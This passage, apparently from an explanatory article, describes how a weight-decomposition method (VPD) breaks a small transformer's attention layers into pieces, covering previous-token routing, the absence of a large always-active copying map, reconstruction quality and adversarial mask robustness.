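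This result is consistent with the earlier condition for a clean split. Up to 768 input directions can be linearly independent, so each of the 226 live value pieces could read one feature and ignore the other 225. The output matrix's 97 pieces write at most 97 independent directions, so the contributions of the 226 value pieces must overlap there. Even so, the output pieces the team describes respond to particular contexts.

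The pieces don't simply correspond to one feature each, either. In one prompt, several pieces of differing generality carry the information about a single bracket. The prompt has an opening angle bracket followed by "u", a comma and "v", and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. In layer 1, the same search as for the princess sentence kept eight value pieces at the opening bracket and five output pieces at "v". Three of the value pieces respond mainly to angle brackets, while others respond to delimiters in general or to the start of a text. Removing the five output pieces lowered the probability to 0.015.

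### Moving information from the previous token

This model's previous-token behaviour, which moves information from each token to the next, may be the closest thing it has to a copying layer. Head 1 of layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most other heads in the layer also attend to that token to some extent.

VPD describes this routing with two rank-one pieces, one in the query matrix that is important on 96.7% of tokens and one in the key matrix that is important on 99.8%. Both are largest in head 1 but have substantial weights in other heads, and together they raise attention to recent tokens in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on attention to recent tokens.

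They then asked whether the heads move the same information. They compared the directions that each head's combined value and output matrix reads and writes, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The overlap score ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Without the weighting, two random heads of this size score about 0.14.

The overlap in what the heads read was about the same as for random matrices or slightly lower, and the overlap in what they write was about the same or slightly higher. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. They think the heads may read different directions so that the layer can move more information than one head could. Five of the six heads seem to be involved, and with randomly chosen directions they could together read 5 × 128 = 640 of the 768 dimensions.

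The previous-token map could therefore have a high rank, although VPD doesn't represent it as one high-rank component. The two routing pieces form a general mechanism that selects which position to attend to, and they are active almost all the time. The many value pieces, which determine what information to move, are narrower, and which of them are active depends on what the previous token contains.

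### Is any large group always active?

If a copying layer were one mechanism, it would appear as a large group of pieces that are all important on every token. Bushnaq and colleagues report no such group, and their averages rule out the largest candidates. A group that is important on every token can't contain more pieces than the layer's average number of important pieces per token. The highest average is 92.0, for all six matrices in the last layer, but using the full value matrix of even one head on every token would require 128 pieces. In layer 1, the average is 18.9 and the two routing pieces account for about two of those, so any other such group there has at most 16 pieces.

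The nearly permanent pieces that the team describes are single ones, and they include the two routing pieces and a key piece in the last layer. That layer's output matrix also has a piece that the team likens to a bias. Removing that piece essentially destroys the angle-bracket prediction, probably because it helps set the typical size of activations.

The two routing pieces are both active on at least 96.5% of tokens. With about 10,000 pieces to choose from, merging them saves bits under the description-length formula unless α, the number of bits for each strength, is above about 370. The merged component controls the attention pattern and has rank two, so it isn't a high-rank linear map. The clustered components in the bracket example have higher ranks but are not always active. One contains at least three value pieces from two layers and is important mainly on opening angle brackets.

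The model has no large permanent map, possibly because a transformer's residual stream already carries vectors forward, so it doesn't need weights to copy them. The remainders are unlikely to contain an indispensable map, since removing all of them raises the cross-entropy only from 2.71 to 2.72.

But VPD's penalties could hide a map whose directions each matter only slightly. A training batch has 32,768 token positions. With the frequency penalty at half weight, the penalty per use is 1 + ½ log₂(32,769), or about 8.5, for a piece used at every position, and 1.5 for a piece used once in the batch. The importance coefficient is 0.0002, so marking one direction as important at every position adds about 0.0017 to the loss. A map of rank 768 used at every position would add 1.3, while the penalties for the entire decomposition totaled only 0.22 at the end of training.

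VPD should still find such a map if the model can't work without it, because removing the map would raise the reconstruction loss by more than it would lower the penalty. VPD would mark a weak direction as unimportant if that direction lowers the reconstruction loss by less than 0.0017. The SPD paper suggested inserting an identity matrix as a check, and doing so in this model would test how well VPD finds a map that the model needs.

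The clustering can miss pieces that work together across token positions, because it compares importances only at the same position. A value piece acts at the position the information comes from, and an output piece acts at the position where it arrives, so the clustering might not join them even if they always work together. This wouldn't hide a group that is active at every position, but it could hide a map that the model uses only for certain tokens.

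### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The pieces add up almost perfectly to the original model, but the pieces marked as important don't fully account for its predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy without the remainders. They also report how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached that cross-entropy.

| Pieces kept | Cross-entropy | Share of training compute |
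|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

If the supposedly unimportant pieces had no effect, the second, third and fourth rows of figures would be the same. The rows differ, so the pieces evidently contribute something together, even if each contributes little. This is another reason to be cautious about concluding that there is no weak, high-rank map.

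The adversarial results are worse. A longer search for damaging masks produces the following differences from the original predictions:

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The longest searches therefore make the model much worse than uniform guessing, although they change only pieces and remainders that should be removable. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary or even desirable, but they expect that much better results are possible. They are unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

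They also acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a piece is, and that rank and frequency of use are only substitutes. Another concern is that VPD ablates pieces separately before clustering them, which is stricter than ablating a finished component as a whole. They don't know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues include no larger decomposition and put the scale reached so far at about 10⁸ parameters. The Gemma 2 models, for which large collections of sparse autoencoders are available, are one to three orders of magnitude larger. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested weight decomposition on a network with a known amount of interference to see whether it separates the interference from the connections the network uses.
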